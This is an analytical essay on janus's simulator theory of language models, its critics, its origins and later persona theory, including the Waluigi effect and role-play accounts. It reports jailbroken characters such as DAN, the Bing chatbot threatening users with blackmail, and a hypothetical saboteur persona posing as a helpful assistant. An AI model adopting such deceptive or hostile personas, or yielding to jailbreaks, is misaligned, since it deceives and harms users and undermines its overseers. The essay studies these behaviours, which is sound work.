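Suppose a story has a lighthouse keeper who wants the lamp lit so that a ship can pass safely, and a wrecker who lives off what washes ashore and wants the lamp dark. The text so far ends with "The keeper got to the top of the stairs. The lamp was", and a base model gives "lit" a probability of 0.6 and "out" a probability of 0.4 (all figures here are invented). Adding the title *Famous Shipwrecks of the Northern Coast* at the top of the page might change the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, even though the characters' goals and the model's parameters stay the same.

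If the model is an agent, it should be possible to say which character it sides with. It would hardly give the wrecker such a plausible lie about the oil if it sided with the keeper, yet two lines later it has the keeper see through the lie. One could reply that the model serves an author who wants suspense. janus accepts that there is often an implied author with separate intentions, but this author depends on the prompt as much as the characters do. If the same night were retold as a coroner's report, both the suspense and the author who wants it would disappear.

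The simulator account explains the story easily, perhaps too easily. Suppose the model writes the scene a hundred times and saves the ship in ninety. Someone who suspects a hidden goal will say that the model is biased in favour of keepers, and a simulator theorist will say that the bias comes from stories. Settling this would require comparing the rollouts with what human authors write under the same titles. If the model saved the ship more often than human authors did, in coroner's reports as well as in adventure stories, that would be strong evidence against the simulator account.

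### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it, so a text predictor may need to be more intelligent than the people whose text it predicts.

Yudkowsky's clearest example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. The string is quick to compute, but for a good function nobody knows a feasible way to recover the text from it. It takes no great intelligence to type "the gulls are late tonight", compute its hash and post the hash followed by the phrase. A model predicting the page reaches the hash first, so it would have to break the function to predict the phrase. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to manage this, but uses the example to show that the training task can demand more than human ability. He also gives more ordinary cases. Scientific papers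 report experimental results that the scientists themselves could not have predicted, and predicting a person's mistake requires knowing which mistake is coming, which the person doesn't need to know to make it. He concludes that systems trained on a task so different from what humans do would probably not think like humans, and that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators.

As an argument against a human ceiling, this succeeds, but janus never proposed such a ceiling. The simulator essay says that a system able to predict everything in its data would be more formidable than any of the people in it. Chess illustrates how that could happen. A commenter called titotal objected to Yudkowsky that a model trained on human games would learn only human chess. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events, so one could start the record with a statement that White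 wins. Suppose that human players find a strong move 20 per cent of the time and otherwise make an ordinary one, and that White goes on to win 90 per cent of games after the strong move and 50 per cent after the ordinary one. Among the games that White wins, the share with the strong move is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9 + 0.8\times 0.5} \approx 0.31$$

An accurate predictor given "White wins" will therefore play the strong move 31 per cent of the time instead of 20, and it gains a similar advantage at every turn. It can play better than any of the people it learned from ever did.

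In practice the gain may be small. janus cited the Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions from records in which the reward comes first, and claimed that it matched the best results in its field after training on random behaviour. A reader who had run such tests corrected this, reporting that on simulated robot tasks a Decision Transformer trained on random data reached only about 4 per cent of what it achieved with expert data. The original paper's evidence on random data came from a toy example.

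The hash example is a stronger objection to the word "simulator" than to any claim about intelligence. A simulation of the person at the keyboard would think of a phrase, compute its hash, print the hash and then print the phrase, in the same order as the person. Training steers the model away from this. If the model chose a phrase first, it would put nearly all its probability on one hash, and the hash in the text would almost always be a different one. As in the Canberra table, confident wrong predictions incur a high loss. A model that can't invert the hash function minimizes its expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over the possible characters.

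Sampling from such a model produces a random-looking string followed by an unrelated phrase. For a common hash of 64 characters, each with sixteen possible values, the chance that the phrase matches the string is about one in $10^{77}$. In the human texts they always match. janus wrote that, as a model improves at prediction, its rollouts become statistically indistinguishable from the training data. For text like this, only a predictor with enough computing power to reverse the hash would produce such rollouts.

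In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, agreed that GPT is best seen as a predictor, but asked how it gets its most useful results. A model can predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it can predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought. Christiano expected this to remain an empirical question until long after AI had transformed the world's economy. He also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction reveals much. His example was a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games without doing anything difficult.

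Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that human brains also learn by predicting what their senses will deliver, and that this task has no upper limit either. He argued that brains and language models differ instead in their data and resources. With limited resources, a system can often predict a person's systematic errors most efficiently by going through the process that produces them. This would make a predictor something of an imitator after all, at least in places.

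*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives a more general reason to distrust Yudkowsky's closing slogan. "Predictor" describes the model's training task. In that sense humans are predictors too, of what they will see and hear next, but nobody thinks this explains how humans think. The same applies to "simulator" if it is meant to describe how a model works inside.

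### What kind of simulation it is

*LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* identifies the LessWrong writer Habryka as the reviewer who called the core thesis of janus's essay wrong. Habryka disputes the mechanism. Simulating a system means learning how it changes from one moment to the next and applying that rule repeatedly. A model that did this for the whole Earth, including the people who wrote its training data, would predict the data perfectly, but no existing model has anything close to the computing power required. When GPT-4 gets a hard sum or an obscure geography question, it presumably solves the problem however it can, without first simulating the mind of someone solving it. Even a human actor playing a physicist thinks about many things the physicist wouldn't, such as the period, the script and which scenes will be difficult.

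A reply under the review separates two readings of "GPT is a simulator". In the first, sampling from GPT is a simulation whose state is the text, and GPT supplies the rule for getting from one state to the next. In the second, GPT contains a model of the physical Earth and runs it forward to predict what people will type. The reply defends only the first reading, in which each step adds one token, and leaves open how the model computes its probabilities within that step. janus had made much the same point in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, saying that predictors with a sampling loop are simulators.

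Habryka then asked what the word rules out if it implies so little. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing itself, also works through a game state by state. The defender answered that nobody can give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and have it continue in his style. It will look for the best move, because its training works to remove the variation in quality and style that a language model's training preserves. This difference is real and follows directly from the penalty.

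The first reading is much easier to defend, and janus's words mostly support it. But the essay also says that training gives models a direct incentive to reverse-engineer the physics of the training distribution, with the word "semantic" in brackets before "physics", where readers could easily miss it. LessWrong's page on simulator theory went further and described what models learn as the mechanics underlying our world. Habryka and one of the essay's defenders agreed that this was an overclaim. In a later comment, janus wrote that the essay mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things, and that readers who found it controversial had mostly misread it.

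If so, the concept adds vocabulary but no new facts. The defender who distinguished the two readings conceded that thinking in terms of simulators is no more accurate than thinking in terms of next-token prediction, but valued it for making longer thoughts manageable. Turner, whom *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* names as a more qualified critic, thought that even this could mislead, since saying that GPT-4 was simulating someone who would write a given text sounds like an explanation of why it wrote the text but isn't one. Turner still credited the essay with pointing out how inaccurate the earlier talk of oracles and agents had been, and few people dispute this negative half of janus's argument.

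Thinking of a language model as a simulator and thinking of it as a next-token predictor sometimes lead to different predictions. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* gives examples in which a model reviews nonexistent films in the voices of characters known for their honesty. If the model were simulating honest people, they should admit that they had never heard of the film, but they review it anyway. Next-token prediction explains this, since a heading that announces a film review is nearly always followed by a review from someone who has seen the film. A simulator theorist can reply that the model is simulating the whole document, in a world where the film exists. That seems right, but one would be unlikely to think of it before seeing the output unless one asked what usually follows such a heading.

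One defender proposed a rule of thumb that is still useful for base models, which is to work out what kind of process most probably produced the text so far and expect what that process would produce next. Habryka objected that current models know more than any human, so no real process could have produced some of their text. The defender then restricted the rule to base models and gave an example. It is hard to get a base model to write a rap about the benefits of blood donation that is careful about the evidence, because hardly any rap writers write that way. The usual remedy is a prompt that implies the author is one of the rare ones who would. Habryka found this narrower version more reasonable.

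Habryka also objected to conclusions people had drawn from the essay. Some had argued that models could never outperform humans at certain tasks because they only simulate humans, and Habryka pointed out that models had since done so on several of those tasks. Others had argued that more powerful models of the same kind would be safe because they would be more faithful simulations. Neither conclusion follows from the first reading, and the prediction orthogonality thesis counts against the second conclusion, because a more faithful simulator can also produce a more capable villain. One of the essay's defenders wanted to replace "GPT is a simulator" with "GPT currently produces simulations", which describes the text these models have produced so far but not what a stronger one will do.

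## Which parts of the simulator argument came from use and which from machine learning

janus has said plainly where the word "simulator" came from. It was never a conscious choice. After "hours of GPT gameplay" the word came by itself, because janus was "obviously running simulations", and the essay introduces the reasons for preferring it as "rationalizations". In a later review of the essay, janus added that most of its ideas had formed about two years before it appeared, which puts them close to the months of AI Dungeon and the Loom.

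This is good evidence about the word and the dates, but weaker evidence about the argument, which has several premises that may have come from different places. One way to sort them is to imagine a user with unlimited access to GPT-3 who reads only its rollouts and knows nothing about how OpenAI made it. Any premise this user could discover counts as observed behaviour, and the rest must come from facts about training or from earlier alignment theory.

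| Premise | Source of janus's support for it | Could someone reach it another way? |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards a base model only for matching the next-token probabilities of its data | A fact about training: the properties of log-loss | Not from rollouts alone |
| The data record people with incompatible aims, and text that nobody's aims explain | A fact about the training data | Partly from use, since rollouts come in many voices |
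| A predictor can continue a text about an agent without sharing the agent's aims | Earlier alignment theory: Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, applied to prediction | Yes, by watching a model write opposed characters |
| Running the model forward produces whole courses of events | Use, in texts of up to hundreds of pages | Yes, from the early history of language models |
| Characters appear and vanish while the model stays the same | Observed behaviour, and the fact that sampling leaves the parameters alone | Yes, from short samples and knowledge of the data |
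| Training gives the model no reason to steer the text | A fact about training: no rollouts take place, unlike in a GAN | Not from rollouts alone |
| The categories of agent, oracle, genie and tool fit the model badly | Alignment theory for the categories, behaviour and training for the misfit | Yes, by comparing the definitions with the training objective |
| Failure on one prompt doesn't show a limit of the model | Observed behaviour | Yes, by systematic experiments with prompts |
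| A predictor can outdo the people whose records it learned from | Published machine-learning results, which janus partly misreported | Yes, by calculating with conditional probabilities |

The imaginary user would work out much of the argument, but would not learn that training rewards only accurate prediction or that it gives the model no reason to steer the text. Without these two premises, the essay would only describe GPT-3's output. They are janus's grounds for expecting the same of any other model trained this way.

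### What use contributed

Using the models contributed most to the premises about long texts, vanishing characters and how ability depends on the prompt. The idea of generating text from a language model was already old, and janus traces it to Claude Shannon, who in 1951 described running letter statistics "in reverse" to produce samples. But now a model wrote well enough that someone would want to read three hundred pages of its output.

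janus's recollections also separate seeing GPT-3 from using it for a long time, a difference that the historical claim tends to blur. According to the essay, the idea of how far prediction might go struck janus on first seeing GPT-3's outputs. That takes an afternoon. The hundreds of hours seem to have supplied the rest, including the habit of treating each text as a world with things in it. In the AI Dungeon days janus was already calling some of the stories "historical simulations", so the word described what janus was doing before it described what the model was.

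Other people who used such models arrived at different concepts. Gwern had used GPT-3 at least as seriously as janus, but described it as a role-playing agent. A commenter on the essay had given GPT-3 the first two moves on each side of a chess game. It continued the game at length, with moves the commenter judged excellent, before it started producing illegal ones. The commenter was impressed, but couldn't see GPT-3 as a simulator and proposed "speculator" instead. janus replied that "speculator" makes the model sound like the one acting, when it is the characters who act. Another commenter had tried an open model called RWKV without a chat interface. Given the start of a quotation, it produced a list of quotations from different people, and it added a publication date and a copyright notice to a short magazine article. "Simulating people" seemed to this commenter to be the wrong description.

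Long use was probably not enough to produce the simulator concept. If it had been, janus, Gwern and nostalgebraist should have agreed more than they did. According to janus, their agreement came from intensive first-hand experience, but it was mainly about how badly the usual tests measured GPT-3. Even that complaint draws on knowledge of training, since nostalgebraist argued that the tests did not reward what training had rewarded.

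### What rollouts could not show

janus and Gwern had seen much the same kind of output and disagreed over whether there was an agent behind it. More output would hardly have settled the matter, because a perfect role-player and a rule with nobody behind it would write the same stories. janus's answer was to look at how the model had learned, since predictive training never scores the consequences of its output.

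The same limit applies to the claim about probabilities. Suppose a user samples the continuation of "The capital of Australia is" a thousand times and gets "Canberra" seven hundred times. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

so the model's probability for "Canberra" very likely lies between 0.67 and 0.73. This is a good measurement of the model. To learn that the model matches its data, however, the user has to know how often web pages have "Canberra" after those words, and to learn that training rewards the match, the user has to know the penalty. The Loom could display token probabilities directly, which would save the thousand samples but not supply either of the missing facts.

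As janus notes, a perfectly trained GAN would also produce samples that nobody could tell from the real data. Its rollouts would look like those of a perfect predictor, although only the GAN's training can reward avoiding difficult material. With imperfect models, a user might notice something missing, such as the hands in the anime portraits. But a base model that seldom writes long proofs may have learned from data in which people seldom write them.

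Both facts about training were easy to find. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, described it in one sentence as trained simply to predict the next word in a large body of internet text. Almost everyone who used GPT-3 in 2020 probably knew this before typing a first prompt. The user who knows only rollouts is therefore hypothetical, and janus was never in that position. In addition to the early bots, janus described in a later comment a 2.7-billion-parameter model that janus had trained from scratch on records of chess games. It played short games at the level of a good club player but made more and more senseless moves in long ones. It isn't clear whether janus trained it before or after writing the essay, but it means janus can't serve as an example of someone who only used models and never trained them.

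janus also brought a good deal of alignment theory. The essay lists goal-directedness, inner and outer alignment, and myopia among the concepts its author thought with all the time. One other possible source drops out. Several readers noticed a resemblance to predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their senses, and janus says that they knew nothing of it when writing the essay.

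In rough terms, janus probably discovered the concept through use and justified it afterwards with machine learning. But the two can't be neatly separated, because what people know about a model affects how they interpret its output. When a character vanishes, someone who already knows that GPT-3 is predicting text will see the end of a scene, whereas someone who thinks of it as a chatbot may see a fault. The essay also reached its final form at Conjecture after comments from several alignment researchers, which may have shaped the published argument.

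### A claim that prompting could not correct

One of janus's supporting claims, taken from the research literature, was that a Decision Transformer could learn first-rate skill from random behaviour. This was wrong, as the model trained on random behaviour reached only about 4 per cent of the performance it achieved with expert data.

The commenter who supplied that figure also corrected janus's claim that models like GPT now led the field in games. janus had cited a study of Atari games as evidence, but in that study an ordinary reinforcement-learning method trained on a single game beat a Decision Transformer trained on many. The researchers had written that they were not trying to match specialised agents.

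It is easy to see how random data could contain too little. Suppose a task takes ten steps in a row, each with four possible actions, of which one is right. A random record gets all ten right with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} \approx 10^{-6}$$

or about once in a million records. A model asked for a high reward would have almost no examples to go on. It could still do well by piecing together good steps from different records, but it would have to work out which steps were good, and that gets harder as tasks get longer.

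janus's general point survives, because it also follows from conditional probability, as with a model that plays stronger chess once it is told that White wins. What it lost was its most striking piece of experimental support. No amount of time with GPT-3 would have exposed the mistake. A careful reading of the original paper might have, but the figure of 4 per cent had to come from somebody who had trained the models.

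### Earlier and independent versions

People had worked out parts of the argument before GPT-3 existed. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, for fear that the full model would be misused. Gurkenglas (2019) responded with *Implications of GPT-2*. The post is only a few sentences long, and janus quotes it in full as the earliest text they know of that asks what would follow if language modelling really worked. Gurkenglas proposed having a future version write one side of a Turing test, a conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human, and then having it play AI safety researchers. Gurkenglas also pointed out that this would be a source of superintelligence that "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers", the agents of the older theory.

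In the discussion under the post, someone defending the proposal argued that a model learns to recognise how intelligent a speaker is, because this helps it predict what the speaker will say, and that it would therefore continue an intelligent speaker's words intelligently. A sceptic imagined a model that gives a harmful answer now to make its later predictions easier. The defender replied that training rewards only immediate accuracy, that people introduce the chat only after training is over, and that the model's predictions don't affect which examples it trains on next. Three years later, janus made the same argument about the missing incentive. The sceptic eventually restated the worry as one about a model that has learned to pursue something other than its training objective. janus makes an exception for this case by requiring the model to be "inner-aligned".

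None of this was based on long use of GPT-2. At first, outsiders could not run the full model, and Gurkenglas describes no sessions with either version. The sceptic doubted that GPT-2 could finish sorting a list of four numbers, and a commenter answered that the small model produced lists "somewhat more sorted than not". Near the end, two people compared opening lines for the imagined conversation, and one said it would be a good idea to develop a theory of which prompts work better. That was more than a year before AI Dungeon players could use GPT-3.

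*Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (Byrnes, 2019) is more theoretical. Byrnes thought that people might build AGI, meaning AI with general abilities like a human's, by self-supervised learning, and that the safety problems would then differ from those of reinforcement learning and perhaps be more manageable. He labelled the post as brainstorming. In the comments on a follow-up post, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, someone argued that nothing in the training signal pushes a predictor towards making later predictions easier, and Byrnes replied that he had made the same argument a few weeks before. The follow-up concerns a case where that argument might fail. If somebody puts the predictor in an environment that reacts to its answers, and it models those reactions, its answers could become manipulative.

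Byrnes was reasoning about a hypothetical system that fills in hidden parts of a file, so he hardly needed experience with any particular model. He identified the missing incentive, but he still hoped to build an oracle, though a safe and unambitious one. Reasoning from the training signal did not lead him to replace the oracle category, which is some evidence that janus's distinction between the rule and the characters came more from watching characters than from that kind of reasoning.

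Some people who weren't heavy users were also dissatisfied with the old categories. A commenter on *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2* imagined asking a superhuman language model to complete a sentence about a brilliant solution to alignment, and observed that the idea didn't seem to fit most AI safety work. janus cites an earlier warning from the alignment researcher Alex Flint that thinking in terms of agents makes the range of possible machines look narrower than it is. They also quote an outsider to the field who had looked at GPT-3 and could find none of the goals and utility functions that alignment researchers talked about.

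The closest anticipation of the simulator argument came within weeks of GPT-3's release, when David Chalmers drew most of the distinction between simulator and simulacra without using those terms. *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, July 2020) collected the first reactions of nine philosophers. In his, Chalmers compared GPT-3 to a chameleon, then suggested that it might instead be an engine that drives many agents, and that perhaps it is those agents we should assess for agency and consciousness.

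Chalmers doesn't report any long sessions with GPT-3. The outputs he mentions are a made-up interview with himself and answers to some letter puzzles from the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. (If abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to? GPT-3 sensibly answered iijjll.) He knew how OpenAI had trained the model, though, and had worked in an AI laboratory as a graduate student.

Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, had asked GPT-3 for a story about the mathematician Georg Cantor visiting Hilbert's hotel, and had tested it on a language she invented. She noticed that GPT-3 has no coherent identity or beliefs across contexts. If the prompt introduces a Sarah who likes science, the model continues as Sarah and praises science, and if it introduces a Bob who thinks science is nonsense, the model continues as Bob and criticizes it. She attributed this behaviour to the training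 data, which many different agents had produced.

It probably didn't take hundreds of hours with GPT-3 to see that it was not a single agent. Gurkenglas and Byrnes had noted the missing incentive before GPT-3 appeared, and Chalmers and Askell described the changing characters shortly afterward, apparently after using it much less than janus had. This doesn't count against the more modest claim that janus came to the idea through long use. Janus also seems to have been the first to combine these observations into a general category covering storms and courtrooms as well as people, with an argument for why the older categories fail.

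Two later works show other possible routes but don't establish who was first. *Social Simulacra* (2022), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, appeared shortly before janus's essay. It used GPT-3 to fill a planned online community with invented members and posts, so that designers could see what might go wrong. janus added a note to the essay calling the paper the first published work they had seen that treats GPT in this way. The paper came from using GPT-3 to build a tool rather than from exploring the model freely.

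Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, published three months after janus's essay, started from the training data. Individual people write documents to achieve particular goals, and a language model is trained only on the documents. To predict the next word, it can still infer what sort of person probably wrote the text so far, and that inference shapes the continuation. For evidence, Andreas, a researcher at MIT, surveyed published experiments rather than relying on his own impressions of a model. He may have come across the essay, but his argument doesn't depend on it. His argument is also narrower than janus's, because it is about the agents behind texts and is less useful for explaining a weather report or a scene with several characters.

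### Training without the idea

If knowing how models are trained had been enough, someone who trained text generators should have had the simulator idea years earlier. janus asked Andrej Karpathy, who wrote a popular 2015 tutorial on recurrent networks that produce text one character at a time, whether he had ever thought about what would happen if language modelling really worked. According to janus, Karpathy said no and seemed as puzzled as janus was about why he hadn't.

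This is one participant's account of a conversation about what someone had failed to think seven years earlier, but published work from the time is consistent with it. janus quotes *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, a 2016 Google Brain paper that justified better language models by their benefits for speech recognition and translation. The paper described training some of the best models of the day and reported that bigger ones did better, but it did not discuss where that might lead.

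janus hadn't asked either, despite playing with similar bots and knowing how they worked. Both knowledge and play were there by 2015, and the idea was not. The models were different, though. A recurrent network of that period could produce a fair imitation of the layout of a Shakespeare play, with speeches that made no sense, and there were no characters in it whose goals anyone could have told apart from the model's. janus dates the change of mind to GPT-3, on seeing what a lower loss looked like on the page. Gurkenglas needed only GPT-2. It may be that a sufficiently good model did more than either long use or technical training to make the idea thinkable, and that heavy users got there early partly because they were looking at one.

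### What the name added

A LessWrong reviewer of janus's essay "Simulators" had worked with GPT models and already knew the low-level facts it lists, so the essay at first seemed obvious and underwhelming. Before reading it, the reviewer had often met claims about GPT that sounded wrong, such as the claim that it is an agent trying to maximise something, and could argue against each one separately with some effort. Afterwards, the reviewer could answer all of them by saying that the other person wasn't thinking of GPT as a simulator. The reviewer thought this was because a name turns a series of reasoning steps into one.

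Another commenter agreed with janus that the essay's claims were mostly obvious to people who had "played with / thought about" language models. The commenter wasn't surprised that the claims were new to readers who knew the theory of goal-directed agents but had little experience with practical systems. The slash implies "or", so the phrase also covers people who reached the claims by thinking about the models.

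The name "simulator" is the part of the essay that most plausibly came from use. But it provides the least evidence, because calling GPT a simulator gives nobody a new reason to believe that it is one. The reviewer also found the name's effect on other people disappointing. They would agree with the remark and upvote it, then go back to discussing GPT as a single being with its own character, perhaps Buddhist, racist or power-hungry.

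## The persona concept, from role-play to the trained assistant

Describing GPT-3 as a single being with its own character is a mistake. It is much less of a mistake with ChatGPT, because users get answers from much the same polite, well-informed assistant from one day to the next. Persona theory tries to explain where this assistant comes from.

### Persona, simulacrum and network

A persona is a stable character that a model enacts. In the lighthouse story, the keeper, the lamp and the storm are all simulacra, but only the keeper could be a persona, because he has beliefs and aims that a reader could use to predict what he will do next. The network is the set of parameters that turns the text so far into next-token probabilities. It produces the storm the same way it produces the keeper's lines.

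In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use "the Assistant" only for the character whose replies the network predicts, and "AI assistant" for the whole product a company deploys. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs or goals to a network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in novels.

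The boundary between persona and simulacrum is blurry. One reader of the essay thought that even an automated weather station has a simple persona, since it generates text. Another preferred to talk about text-generating processes, because a base model can also continue a series of market prices. But if a weather station has a persona, the word means much the same as "simulacrum" and no longer helps us ask what a chatbot wants.

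A developer can get a rudimentary Assistant without any post-training. The prompt is a script containing some sample conversations between a user and a helpful assistant, followed by the real user's question and a label for the assistant's reply. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 version with fourteen sample conversations. The base model is still predicting text, but the script makes a helpful reply very probable.

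### The Waluigi effect

Waluigi is the spiteful double of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect* records that janus (@repligate on Twitter) responded to a discussion of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot with "Waluigi Effect!!" on 20 February 2023. The next day janus used the phrase to explain DAN, a rule-breaking character that users had coaxed out of ChatGPT. Cleo Nardo's long theoretical post about the effect appeared on LessWrong on 2 March, so people were using the name for things they had seen in conversations before anyone published the full argument.

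Nardo claimed that once developers train a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to elicit the exact opposite. One reason is that a character with the property and a character with its opposite have nearly everything else in common. Picking one character out of a million equally likely ones takes about twenty bits of information, and reversing one of that character's traits takes only one more. Stories also lead readers to expect reversals. The Bing chatbot's hidden prompt included a rule against discussing life, sentience or emotions, and one commenter asked what people had expected other than a character who resented such rules.

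Another reason is that a villain may be pretending. As an example with invented figures, suppose a network starts with three hypotheses about the assistant it has to write, and the developers train it on answers that politely correct a user's mistake.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of giving such an answer | After one answer | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest helper | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
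| Flatterer | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Saboteur posing as a helper | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The last two columns are calculated by multiplying each character's starting probability by its chance of giving such an answer, once or ten times, and rescaling so that each column adds up to one. Training eliminates the flatterer and makes the saboteur more likely than before. This is a problem because no amount of training on answers that both the saboteur and the helper would give can separate them. But the saboteur is one-fifth as likely as the helper both before and after training, so the calculation doesn't show that training favours the saboteur over the helper it imitates.

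Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation will always end with the villain. A polite reply could come from either character, but a rude one rules out Luigi, who is always polite, so the conversation can shift from Luigi to the villain but not back. Nardo cited conversations in which the Bing chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again.

The weak premise is that polite replies leave the odds unchanged. A commenter showed the mistake with a toy case in which Luigi always writes A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Every A is then twice as probable if the speaker is Luigi. After $n$ of them in a row, the probability of Waluigi is

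$$P(\text{Waluigi}) = \frac{1}{1+2^n}$$

which shrinks so fast that the chance of ever seeing a B is only one half, however long the conversation lasts.

Another commenter showed that part of the conclusion still holds for a model with a short context window. If the window holds ten replies, the model can never take more than ten A's into account, so its probability for Waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025. The chance of a B at each step therefore never falls below 1 in 2,050, and a B will eventually appear. If Waluigi then keeps writing B, the window fills up with B's and Luigi never returns. The chance of at least one B in the first thousand replies is about 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a model that can take in the whole conversation. The argument depends heavily on the window being short. With a window of a hundred replies, the chance of a B at each step drops to less than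 one in $10^{30}$ once the window is full of A's.

Nardo accepted the correction and agreed that the change isn't inevitable. A conversation can also get stuck in other ways, such as endlessly repeating one word. Other readers objected that fiction has plenty of heroes who pretend to be villains. One reported that ChatGPT gave a single forbidden answer under a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's rules) and then went back to behaving well. Someone replied by asking how that reader knew this wasn't Waluigi pretending again. If good behaviour counts as pretence, hardly any conversation could be evidence against the theory.

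*thoughts on the waluigi effect* points out a narrower problem with the general claim. Training for a simple property need not make its opposite easier to elicit if both are already common in the training data. Politeness seems to be such a property, since a base model is trained on plenty of rude text before its developers reward it for being polite.

Nardo relied on conversations, jailbreak prompts and a theory about how stories go, and was good at writing the prompts. When a reader couldn't get a jailbroken character to keep discussing forbidden things, Nardo succeeded on the first try, and suggested that the reader's story had failed because it made the character prove his loyalty twice on one page. Nardo admitted that such judgements were hard to explain. The post expressed its theory in mathematical terms such as "attractor states", but a reader who admired it still wished for a theory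 precise enough to test.

### Role-play all the way down

In May 2023, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds gave similar ideas a more careful academic form in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Shanahan worked at DeepMind and Imperial College London, and McDonell and Reynolds had written the earlier papers on multiverse generators and prompting. The three wanted a way to talk about chatbots in everyday psychological terms without implying that the network has a human mind.

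Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as continuing a script and playing whatever part the script gives it. The opening prompt describes the part only briefly. The conversation adds detail as it grows, and can override the original description. The Bing chatbot had threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for them. The researchers point out that rejected lovers and rogue AIs are familiar characters in the training data, so the chatbot will tend to play one if a user steers the conversation towards such a story, perhaps without meaning to.

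Shanahan and colleagues say that a base model has no authentic voice of its own. In their view, behind one role there is only another, so a dialogue agent is "role-play all the way down" and a jailbroken chatbot has not revealed what it is really like. They also warn against taking the comparison with an actor too literally. An actor studies a fixed part in advance, while a language model starts with a range of possible characters and narrows it as the text goes on.

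Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks ChatGPT to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and requests the answer. The user then regenerates that last reply. A person who had chosen an object would name the same one again, but the model will sometimes name a different one that also fits all the earlier answers. If it gives "candle" a probability of 0.7 and "lantern" 0.3, ten attempts will produce both words about 97 per cent of the time.

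This is good evidence that the model never settled on an object, but weaker evidence that nobody is playing, since a bluffing person might also change the answer. Shanahan and colleagues, like janus, base their claim that the simulator has no goals of its own mainly on how a base model works. They offer reported conversations and reasoning from how developers build dialogue agents, but no measurements.

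Not every error needs a role to explain it. In another of their examples, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup names France as the champions. They describe the model as playing a knowledgeable person speaking in 2018. A simpler explanation is that the network had no information about the later result. Role-play is a more useful explanation when the network has information that its character lacks.

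They also concede that their distinction can stop mattering in practice. Once a chatbot can send email, a blackmail letter it sends while role-playing a blackmailer does the same damage as any other.

### What post-training changed

Shanahan and colleagues restricted their account to base models. Commercial chatbots also go through post-training, which is a serious difficulty for simulator theory because janus's argument depends on how predictive training works.

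In the Canberra example, a base model does best by giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.7. Suppose that raters now give the model's answer a score of one for "Canberra" and zero for "Sydney". If $q$ is the probability of "Canberra", the expected score is

$$R(q) = q\cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot 0 = q$$

which is highest at $q=1$. The reward pushes the model away from the probabilities in its original data. It also applies to the model's own rollouts, so janus's argument about the missing incentive doesn't carry over.

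Post-training rewards the same sort of character in conversation after conversation, too. GPT-3's characters disappeared when the scene ended, and that was one of the main reasons for distinguishing them from the model. The Assistant is still there in the next conversation. (Heavy users had noticed early on that post-trained models gave less varied answers, although the first well-known explanation blamed the wrong training method.)

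However, a stable character might still be role-played. In twenty questions, a model that gave "candle" a probability of 0.99 would name it in all ten attempts about 90 per cent of the time. A user would probably conclude that the model had chosen a candle at the start. Similarly, the Assistant could seem permanent because post-training has made every alternative improbable.

One reply to the difficulty, in *preface to simulacra and simulators*, is that chatbots still begin as base models. Developers prompt the base model to write an assistant character, and post-training then develops that persona and makes it the default. Most of the chatbot's knowledge comes from the base model, and there must already be an assistant for the rewards to shape. This shows why simulator theory is still relevant, but it doesn't settle whether the rewards only develop the character or also create something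 else.

### An assistant with too little written about it

When developers first asked a base model to write an AI assistant, they told it very little about who that assistant was. In *the void* (June 2025), nostalgebraist argued that this left a gap in the character, which models have filled partly with whatever people write about language models. In replies to readers, nostalgebraist attributed almost all of an assistant's noticeable traits either to choices people made early on, perhaps without much thought, or to the models filling in the rest. Developers even chose to have the character describe itself as a next-token predictor, which nostalgebraist thinks was a bad choice because the network, rather than the character, does the predicting.

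The essay is about 17,000 words long and draws on the early history of assistants and long transcripts of conversations with them. nostalgebraist wrote it for a general audience and warned LessWrong readers that some facts came from memory. It is best read as an interpretation by someone who knows these models very well.

nostalgebraist's advice was to write the character properly. Developers sometimes separate training in personality from training in being helpful and harmless, but on this view they are always creating somebody, and separating the two only makes them do it more carelessly. A well-written assistant would refuse a harmful request because anyone who knew him would expect him to. One reader answered that companies keep the description thin on purpose, because they feel entitled to remove obviously bad traits but not to decide what a new person should be like.

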